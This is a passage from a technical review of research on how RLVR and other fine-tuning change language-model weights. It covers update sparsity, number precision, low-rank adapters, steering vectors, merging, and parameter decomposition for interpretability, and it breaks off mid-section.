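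The comparison covered ten models and seven algorithms. Some of these algorithms learn from pairs of better and worse answers and have little to do with mathematics, but the pattern also held for models trained to reason:

| Model after training | Algorithm | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
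| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |

GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, has the model write several solutions to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. PPO is an older, related algorithm, and PRIME also rewards intermediate steps. In the models that the researchers examined by layer, nearly all the matrices had similar shares of changed weights, and the changes in most matrices had almost full rank. Only the normalisation weights stayed almost the same.

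Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether it is enough to train only the weights that change. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice on GSM8K and MATH problems, and in the second run they froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The second model solved 72.2% of MATH500 and the first 69.8%, a difference of 12 problems that may be due to chance. So training only those weights was enough, although the researchers needed a full run to identify them.

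They also report that 90.5% of the two models' weights agreed to within 0.00001. The frozen weights agree automatically, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a PRIME run that the researchers followed in detail, about 80% of the weights ended unchanged. If the share was similar here, only about half of the trainable weights reached matching values.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the training text. In RLVR, a model learns from its own solutions, which it was already likely to produce, so small adjustments may be enough. SFT usually uses text from other sources. When they used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct solutions, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Training on preferred and rejected answers that were unlike the model's own text left only about 7% unchanged.

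### A check suited to the number format

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers. Mukherjee's study counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance is larger than the gap for weights below about 0.002, so the count misses some real changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. By this check, 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed the same. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed tolerance and got 77.4% for the same model.

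Under the stricter check, fewer weights counted as unchanged, but RLVR still left more of them unchanged than SFT did. Zhu and colleagues found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6–18.8% after SFT. The fairest comparison is between two models that started from Qwen3-14B and reached similar mathematical performance. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and RLVR left 68.3%.

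### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also compared five RLVR models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but differed in their training data and algorithms. In the 13th layer, about 73% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another, compared with about 60% if the changes were random (Jaccard similarities of about 0.58 and 0.43). The changes formed stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix. In a separate run, the stripes were visible after 240 training steps and stayed in the same places until step 1,200.

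The changes also seemed to avoid the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues computed a low-rank approximation of each matrix and called the weights with the largest values in this approximation "principal weights". RLVR changed these less often than chance would predict, and changed the smallest weights more often. It also barely rotated the principal directions or altered the singular values, while SFT changed both much more. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this finding to design adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. When trained with RLVR, their adapters beat those built on the principal directions on all four mathematics tests, in both a Qwen and a Llama model.

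### Three proposed causes

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with a "three-gate theory", which starts from the idea that each RLVR step can change the model's outputs only slightly. The algorithm shifts probability among solutions the model already produces, and a common safeguard called clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set ratio. The researchers measure the change in outputs by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. For a small move δ in a direction with Fisher information h, the KL divergence is about ½hδ², the same formula as for the rise in loss in a direction with curvature h.

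The geometry of the pretrained weights determines how far they can move in each direction within this limit. If the KL divergence may not exceed 0.0001, a sharp direction with curvature h = 100 allows a move of 0.0014, and a flat one with h = 0.01 allows 0.14. Zhu and colleagues argue that this steers RLVR into flat directions. Calculating the curvature for long solutions would take too much computation, so they use the principal weights as a proxy for the sharp directions.

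Their theorems support only part of this argument. They prove that a small update can't rotate the principal directions far or change the singular values much, provided the singular values are well separated. This holds for small updates in any direction, so it doesn't show that RLVR updates favour flat directions.

The third gate is number precision. Between one power of two and the next, bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values. A change is visible only if it carries the weight more than halfway to the next value:

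| Weight near | Gap to the next value | Smallest visible change | Steps of 0.000001 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | about 1,950 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 | about 240 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 | about 31 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | about 4 |

Suppose that training adds 0.0001 to two weights, one near 0.5 and the other near 0.01. The larger weight rounds back to its old value, while the smaller one moves up by two of the gaps between storable values.

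These sizes are realistic. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, and that most single training steps change them by 0.0000001 to 0.000001. Training programs usually keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit format, where such small steps can add up, and convert it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. The last column of the table shows how many steps in the same direction it takes before the model's output could change.

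### How much precision explains

Limited numerical precision explains nearly all of the weights that appear unchanged from one training step to the next. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the MATH dataset. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Based on the sizes of the weights alone, 95–98% would be expected to stay the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed, while fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 values did. Training therefore adjusts almost every weight, contrary to Mukherjee and colleagues, who described about 70% of them as untouched.

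Zhu and colleagues argue that precision can't be the only cause, because small steps could accumulate over a whole run. A thousand steps of 0.000001 in the same direction add up to 0.001, enough to change almost any weight visibly. If the direction of each step is random, the typical total is only about 0.00003, too little to show in a weight of 0.02. So a large weight that looks unchanged after a long run probably received steps that were very small or mostly cancelled out. Flat and sharp directions could produce such differences, but so could noise in the training signal.

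When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update, the sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figures. They also cite a study in which 32-bit storage removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. Both results suggest that many weights count as unchanged only because their changes are too small for the storage format to record.

Precision could also explain much of the overlap between runs. All five runs started from the same weights, so the same small weights were easy to change in each. Suppose half the weights are small and change visibly in 90% of runs, the other half are large and change visibly in 30%, and everything else is random. Each run then visibly changes 60% of the weights, and the expected Jaccard similarity between two runs is 0.60, slightly more than the measured 0.58. Principal weights also tend to be large,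 which would make visible changes to them rarer. When the researchers left the small weights out of the principal group, its overlap with the changes fell further, as this explanation predicts.

To test the role of geometry, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B before training. They rotated the value and output matrices so that the two rotations cancelled, and in one of the layers they also reordered the attention heads. These alterations left the model's outputs unchanged. After RLVR, the overlap between the weights that changed in this model and those that changed in a normal run had fallen to chance in the altered layers but remained high in the others.

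They call this strong causal evidence for geometry. The test shows that the pattern depends on the pretrained weights and not just on a weight's position in the matrix, but it can't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of size. The rotation replaces each weight with a mixture of others in the same head, so it also changes which weights are small. Reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so a position-by-position comparison would fail anyway.

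Training only selected weights is a more direct test, because it measures accuracy instead of counting visible changes. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 500 steps and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 58.6% |
| The principal half | 55.4% |
| The other half | 56.9% |
| A random 74% | 56.9% |
| The 74% that are small or not principal | 58.4% |

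These results favour their account, but the differences are small and come from one model. Precision may still play a part, because changes to large weights take longer to affect the model's outputs.

### Training method or learning rate

If small steps hide the changes, RLVR and SFT may differ mainly because researchers use different learning rates for them. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates for the models in Mukherjee's study. The median for SFT was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for reinforcement learning and preference training.

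They then separated the effect of the learning rate from that of the training text's source in experiments on distillation, where a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities. The main student was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The student generated the training text in some runs, as in RLVR, and the teacher generated it in others, as is common in SFT.

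At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 85–90% of the weights stayed within 0.000001 of their original values. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, only 52–60% did. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text made much less difference, and in every matched comparison the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as the student's. This is good evidence against the idea that training on a model's own text makes changes sparse. But these experiments used distillation, not RLVR, and Piskorz and colleagues did not compare RLVR with SFT at equal learning rates.

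The learning rate can't be the whole explanation either. Among the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, one trained on preferences at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ kept 76.9% of its weights unchanged. A 70-billion-parameter model that went through SFT at the lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ kept at most 15% unchanged. The number of steps and how consistently they move the weights in the same direction probably matter too.

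The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects how many weights change. The usual choice, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight, so weights with small gradients can still move about as far as others. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that RLVR also works with plain gradient descent, which makes no such adjustment, and that even fewer weights then change.

People usually run RLVR at low learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The sparsity in published models may therefore be typical of RLVR in practice but not essential to how it teaches a model to reason.

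### Merging models trained with RLVR

If separate runs made similar changes in similar places, it should be possible to combine them. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. Wu and colleagues did this with models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Models merged | GSM8K, separately | GSM8K, merged | MATH, separately | MATH, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two RLVR models | 87.3% and 90.8% | 82.4% | 72.5% and 80.1% | 63.0% |
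| Two SFT models | 86.8% and 86.2% | 94.2% | 71.5% and 45.5% | 71.9% |

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. Each RLVR model improved on both scores, but averaging their weights produced a model that did worse than the original. The same happened with the other two RLVR pairs of this size.

Wu and colleagues explain this by the direction of the changes. Compared layer by layer, the changes in two RLVR models were nearly at right angles, so their directions had almost nothing in common. Changes to the same weights can still be at right angles. For example, this happens if one run changes four weights by (1, 1, 1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1, 1, −1). In the RLVR pair in the table, 11.5% of the weights had changed in both models, and about half of these had moved in opposite directions, as expected by chance.

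But unrelated changes need not interfere. Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Wu and colleagues did not report the same measurement for SFT pairs. They also merged a mathematics model with a programming model, both of 1.5 billion parameters, by averaging their weights, which reduced accuracy on a programming test from the programming model's 36.6% to 15.2%. Conflicting directions can't explain much of that loss, because the two models had changed 18.5% of the weights in common and moved only 1.9% in opposite directions.

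Some of the scores are also doubtful. Before merging, the programming model solved 57.3% of MATH but only 4.8% of GSM8K, which is much easier, so the scoring program probably missed many of its answers. The study also reports identical scores for two different merged pairs, which may be a copying error. At 1.5 billion parameters, merging two SFT models also lowered MATH accuracy, from an average of 49.0% to 45.3%. So it is not yet clear whether RLVR models are generally harder to merge.

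Wu and colleagues also developed a method for merging RLVR models. If training moved a weight in opposite directions in the two models, the method keeps the change from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. For the pair in the table, the method raised the merged model's scores to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, about the same as before RLVR.

### Changed weights and the weights that do mathematics

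Training seems to work on several quite different sets of weights, so a map of the changes may not show which weights a model needs to change in order to learn. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) estimated the Fisher information of each weight in Qwen3-1.7B before training it on mathematics. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information preserved 85% of the improvement that full training produced on MATH500, and training the top 5% preserved 99%. Training random sets of the same sizes did substantially worse.

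A model's outputs are sensitive to weights with high Fisher information, so this result seems to conflict with the theory that RLVR learns in flat directions. The principal weights may be a poor proxy for sharp directions, or the weights that RLVR changes most visibly may not be the ones that contribute most to learning. Zhang and colleagues note that the set of weights that supports learning may not be unique. If so, the weights that changed in one run are only one of many sets that could have produced the same improvement.

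The weights that change aren't specific to mathematics. Two of the five runs whose changes overlapped used only programming data. Zhu and colleagues also found that changes avoided the principal weights in models trained to search the web or use software tools. The pattern seems to depend more on the starting model, the number format and the training settings than on the subject of the training.

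A weight can also be essential to mathematics without changing during training. Suppose a model has neurons that add correctly, but it often answers without first writing out the sum they need as input. Training could teach it to write the sum first by changing weights elsewhere. Its arithmetic score would rise, and a map of the changes would show those other weights but not the weights of the adding neurons.

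This fits the layer-removal results of Nepal and colleagues, who found that the same layers were critical for calculation before and after RLVR. But none of the studies of weight changes checked whether RLVR had altered known arithmetic components, such as the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. To connect the changes to mathematics, researchers could restore the original weights in one part of a trained model at a time, then measure separately how well the model sets up a problem and how well it calculates.

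## How small a change to the weights is enough to improve reasoning?

RLVR changes most weights very little or not at all, and a model may need only part of even that small change to reason better. Researchers study this by restricting what training can alter, or by training the whole model and then discarding most of the change. The usual way to restrict training is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

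$$W'=W+AB$$

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d × r and B is r × k, so the added matrix has rank at most r. With d = k = 5,000 and r = 1, W contains 25 million weights and the adapter only 10,000.

### Rank-one adapters

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The training text was 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so this was SFT rather than RLVR. Together, the 448 adapters had under 10 million trainable parameters, less than 0.03% of the number in the model.

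| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

On AIME, the adapters fell short of full fine-tuning by three problems out of 30, so the exact shares are uncertain. The improvement over the original model is much clearer.

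Rank-one adapters are also easy to observe. If A is a single column a and B a single row b, the output for an input x is

$$W'x=Wx+(b\cdot x)\,a$$

Each adapter is a rank-one matrix, so it adds a fixed direction scaled by a single number, the dot product b·x of its input x with a fixed vector b. For any token, 448 of these numbers therefore describe everything the adapters add.

To find out what each adapter responds to, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages in which it was most active and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. About 22% of the adapters responded to one clearly recognisable thing, roughly the same share as for the model's MLP neurons. One responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and another to the position numbers in the names of molecules. The adapters responded more often than the neurons to mathematical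 symbols, problem instructions, final answers and phrases that organise an argument.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the 448 numbers as a combination of a few features from a list of about 2,000. Of these features, 62% had a clear description, such as "Hmm" in a hesitant passage or "is" where it means "equals" in a definition.

These descriptions cover when an adapter is active but not what it does to the answer. Ward and colleagues tried to show an effect by adding adapter directions to the activations, but the results were inconclusive. They had to use more than 50 times the normal strength to see much change, and the model then tended to backtrack repeatedly.

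Ablations gave clearer results. When the researchers set adapters to zero one at a time, those on the gate matrices had the largest average effect on the model's output probabilities. The layers with the largest effects were 44 to 46 and 62. Removing all the attention adapters made the model worse, but it still did better than the original model. Removing all the MLP adapters made it do badly on all three tests, and worse than the original on one.

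Shao and Wu changed only attention's output projection and a few other weights, and obtained most of the gain that similar training gives. The ablation therefore shows only which adapters this model came to depend on.

### Thirteen trained numbers

A rank-one adapter still needs thousands of numbers per matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this with a method called TinyLoRA:

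$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

U, Σ and V contain the top two principal directions of W and their singular values, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

Training 13 such numbers with GRPO raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. With SFT, the scores were only 83% and 84%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, but they alter matrices throughout the model, so the count measures how much information training had to supply, not how many weights changed.

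Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs more capacity than RLVR because the model has to absorb the wording of each example solution, and nothing marks which parts matter. In RLVR, the useful signal is whether each solution was right, which is at most one bit per solution.

The gain from 76% to 91% probably exaggerates the effect of training. In other results from the same study, the same model scores 88.2% before training, 91.8% after training 13 numbers, and 91.7% after full training. Most of the larger gain therefore probably comes from how the researchers prompted or scored the model. Harder tests give better evidence. Averaged over GSM8K and five other tests, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full training.

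Llama models barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters, and they generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen to reach the same performance. One possible reason is that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining.

### The leading part of a full update

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning that was free to change every weight. For each matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and applied singular value decomposition to the difference. They kept only the rank-one piece with the largest singular value, scaled it up to the size of the whole difference, and added it to the original weights. On average, the resulting models reached over 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. For models trained with SFT or distillation, they needed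 many more pieces to get similar results.

That 99% is a ratio of accuracies, not a share of the gain. If training raises a model from 70% to 80% and the rank-one version scores 79%, the ratio is 98.8%, but the rank-one version kept only 90% of the gain. Before training, the model's ratio would already be 87.5%. AIME is a stricter test here because models start from a much lower score. In one run with Qwen3-8B, a version saved after a tenth of the training had 89% of the final accuracy on GSM8K, but only 44% on AIME 2024.

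The leading piece also changes in a fairly regular way during training, so Cai and colleagues could extrapolate it. In the same run, the model averaged 46.3% on six tests after 40% of the training. Extrapolating from the versions saved up to that point raised the average to 53.3%, close to the fully trained model's 53.4%. With two other algorithms, extrapolation closed about half to two thirds of the remaining gap. The method used accuracy on MATH500, one of the six tests, to set the size of the extrapolation, so the results on the other five are stronger evidence.

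Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, discarded the smaller pieces during training instead of afterwards. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated change with its leading piece and continued from there. In a Qwen and a Llama model, this clearly lowered the reward on training problems but changed test accuracy only slightly. Much of what the smaller pieces add may therefore be specific to the training problems.

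The researchers also tested abilities outside mathematics. These are their results for one Qwen model, where the first row is apparently the model from which training started:

| Model | Following instructions | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.7% | 74.6% | 45.0% | 78.3% |
| After RLVR | 78.2% | 74.3% | 52.9% | 77.4% |
| Leading pieces only, enlarged | 74.6% | 71.2% | 49.6% | 73.2% |

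The starting model has none of the smaller pieces, yet does better than the rank-one version on three of the four tests. Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller pieces maintain the model's knowledge and safety, but it is more likely that the enlarged leading piece damages these abilities and that the full update avoids or offsets the damage. The rank-one version also kept only a little over half of the gain on MMLU-Pro.

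### Full rank with one dominant effect

Other measurements seem to contradict the idea that RLVR makes a rank-one change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average rank of the changes was 99.4% of the maximum in DeepSeekMath 7B and 99.5% in Eurus-2 7B. But rank counts every piece that isn't exactly zero, however small or irrelevant. Take this change to a 3 × 3 matrix:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&1.6&0\\0&0&1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

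A weight change given by a diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1.6 and 1.4 has full rank, and its leading piece (the 2) accounts for only 47% of the sum of squared entries. If the inputs in practice are close to (10, 1, 1), the change adds about (20, 1.6, 1.4) to the output, and the leading piece accounts for 99% of the squared size of that addition. Dropping the other two pieces would barely change the output for these inputs, but for an input like (0, 1, 1) it would remove everything the change adds.

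In the example, the 2 has to grow to 2.92 to match the size of the whole change, so the leading piece adds 29.2 instead of 20. In a real matrix the factor can be much larger. If the leading piece has 5% of the squared size, it has to grow about 4.5-fold. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading piece would be too small to have much effect without this enlargement. Their results and those of Cai and colleagues therefore show that the leading direction is a good one to move in, but not that the leading piece produced most of the gain at its original size.

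Rounding can also raise the rank of the weight change. If training added an exactly rank-one matrix to weights stored in bfloat16, some entries of the change would round to zero and others would round up, so the stored difference would usually have nearly full rank.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to write programs, using either strict or loose tests of the programs' speed, and compared the weights of two of these models. Within each layer, the ten largest singular values of the difference explained 10–19% of its squared size. The difference is therefore far from rank one, but it is much more concentrated than a random matrix of the same size, where the top ten would explain less than 1%.

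However, Zheng and colleagues compared two trained models, not a trained model with its starting point. If training changed both models in the same large way, such as by teaching them to write longer solutions, that change would cancel out in the subtraction. Their result therefore doesn't directly contradict the rank-one studies. It does confirm that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Nearly all 64 layers had changed by similar amounts, but swapping only the middle half between the two models transferred the difference in behaviour.

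### One fixed vector per layer

An even simpler change is to add one fixed vector to a layer's output at every token. This is equivalent to giving the layer a new bias, a weight that is added rather than multiplied. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) froze five models from the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained one such vector for each selected layer. They trained the vectors to make the frozen model imitate a version that had gone through RLVR. On most tasks, which included mathematics, science and programming, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain from RLVR.

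A fixed vector can't calculate anything about a particular problem, so the frozen weights must do all the problem-specific computation. The result is therefore good evidence that the original model already had much of the necessary ability. It doesn't show that RLVR alone could have found these vectors, because they were trained using a model that full training had already improved.

The method worked much less well when the model to imitate had not gone through RLVR, or when the researchers added the vector in layers close to the output. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved the results in these late layers.

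The effective direction wasn't unique either. On a science test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set of vectors gave 67.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained seven more sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the last set still gave 62.0%. A direction that works therefore isn't necessarily the one RLVR used.

### Whether training adds mathematics or draws it out

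If 26 bytes or a few fixed vectors can produce most of the improvement, the model may already have learned the mathematics in pretraining, and later training may mainly teach it when to use what it knows. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026), using hybrids of a pretrained base model and a "thinking model", a version trained to write long solutions.

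They first grouped the sentences in the thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model produce such a step. The base model then wrote the solutions while the thinking model read along. Whenever the two disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add. The share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closed depended strongly on how the thinking model had learned to reason. These are the results on MATH500:

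| Thinking model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Thinking model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RLVR | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RLVR | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RLVR | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RLVR | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

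Across GSM8K and two sets of MATH problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four RLVR models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but this figure seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%. They conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. They concede that their vectors may instead be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

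Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the two RLVR hybrids tested worse than their base models. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%.

But the thinking model takes part in every solution, and it may pass on more than timing. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied to 5–12% of the tokens, can't carry enough information to produce the right answers. But in a 1,000-token solution, 100 choices among 15 vectors could carry almost 400 bits, far more than a typical answer requires. There is no evidence that the thinking model passed on answers this way, and a vector for "check the result" is an awkward way to transmit a number, but the vectors could carry enough information to do it.

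The hybrids also closed less of the gap on harder problems than the 76% average. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RLVR models, they closed 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K, but only about 50–60% on the two sets of MATH problems. The rest of the gap could be new ability, or skill at combining steps that a few vectors can't express. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training 196 numbers gave only 29% of the average gain from full training, and training about 100,000 gave 80%. On AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 30.0% with 100,000 trained numbers and to 40.0% with full training, a difference of three problems between the two methods.

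A small change to the weights can also contain a new method. The 57-parameter network in the AdderBoard contest learned to add ten-digit numbers starting from random weights. The rank-one adapters that Ward and colleagues trained contain millions of numbers, so they could hold many procedures that Qwen lacked before it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The case that training only draws out existing ability is therefore much stronger for the fixed vectors and the 13 numbers than for these adapters.

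## Can a model's weights be split into parts that each do one job?

A rank-one adapter is easy to observe because training creates it as a separate piece. Pretrained weights come as whole matrices, with nothing to mark where one job ends and another begins. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix by size, and Merullo and colleagues split matrices by loss curvature, but neither method looks for pieces that the model uses separately. Parameter decomposition does. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

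$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

and trains these parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any input and can do without the rest. Ideally, one part might detect a carry and do nothing in text without sums. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, because networks often represent more features than they have dimensions.

### From attributions to adversarial search

Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and trained those to reproduce the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with it. First, every component was as large as the whole network. Second, researchers had to choose the number of active components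 in advance, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. Third, gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

Their stochastic method, from June 2025, uses rank-one parts that each belong to a single matrix, which takes far less memory. Small trained networks predict each part's causal importance g for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number m between g and 1:

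$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

A part with importance g = 1 stays in place, and one with g = 0 may be removed wholly or partly. The altered network has to give the same output as the original, while a penalty pushes every part's importance towards zero. A part therefore keeps a high importance only if the output depends on it. The method found the right parts in toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, including two on which the earlier method had failed.

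Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers. They recovered the expected two steps in a toy network that copies tokens, then decomposed GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model, using only two sentences about athletes. With so few examples, most of the weights are unused, and training can add computation to them that the original model never performs. To discourage this, they replaced only some of the layers at a time.

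Random removals also tend to miss the worst combinations. Suppose 100 parts judged unimportant each affect an answer's score, 50 raising it by 1 and 50 lowering it by 1. Random values of m typically shift the score by about 3, but removing only the 50 parts that raise the score lowers it by 50. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) therefore adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination at each step. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

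### Why joint removal is too weak a test

A simpler test would remove all the unimportant parts together and check that the output stays the same. Suppose that in 36 + 47, part A raises the score of 83 by 5 and part B lowers it by 5:

| Removed | Change in the score of 83 |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Only A | −5 |
| Only B | +5 |

Removing A and B together changes nothing, so the simple test would allow both to count as unimportant. VPD has to count them as important because it requires that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, including one without the other.

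The simple test also accepts parts that the model doesn't have. A layer that copies a number's position on a circle needs two parts, one for each coordinate. A misleading decomposition could instead give every number its own part, which reads that number's direction and writes it back. For a number at (0.6, 0.8), its own part returns (0.6, 0.8), so one part seems to be enough. But if the part for the number at (1, 0) stays on, it adds (0.6, 0), and the result is (1.2, 0.8). VPD rejects this decomposition because it also requires the output to stay the same when unimportant parts are left in place.

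Interpretability researchers call this kind of fragmentation feature splitting. It is common in transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLP blocks. Transcoders keep using more units as researchers make them larger. By contrast, the number of parts VPD used hardly changed when Braun and colleagues raised the number available from half to four times the usual amount.

### What VPD trains for

VPD splits a model's weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. As few parts as possible should matter on any given input, and every set that includes all the parts that matter must give the original output. Each part should also be simple.

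Training uses five penalties to approach this. The first penalises the difference between a matrix and the sum of its parts, and the second penalises high importance values. The third and fourth penalise KL divergence from the original model's output, one after parts are removed at random and the other after they are removed adversarially. The fifth penalises parts that matter on many inputs. It is needed because two rank-one parts with different jobs can add up to another rank-one matrix, so limiting each part to rank one doesn't guarantee that it does only one job.

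In the paper version, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) liken VPD to a singular value decomposition, except that VPD can use more pieces than the matrix's rank and groups weights by their effects on later computation.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on general text, then decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding. Of the 38,912 parts available, VPD used about 10,000, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

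The table gives the model's loss with different sets of parts, without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
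| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important parts reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but they miss a good deal of it. The decomposition also fails when an adversary searches long enough for a harmful combination. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Complete robustness may be unrealistic, since an adversary can add up many small, accidental effects of unused weights, but Braun and colleagues think a much better result is possible.

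They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less under all three ways of counting parts. But VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. When both were trained on the same objectives, VPD's lead disappeared, although its results depended less on whether the test matched the training objective. Its main advantage is therefore that its parts are pieces of the model's own weights.

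In attention, most query and key parts had weight in every one of a layer's six heads. This alone is weak evidence that heads work together, so the researchers also examined how the parts interact. Leaving out position codes, a query part c and a key part c′ contribute this much to head h's attention from position i to position j:

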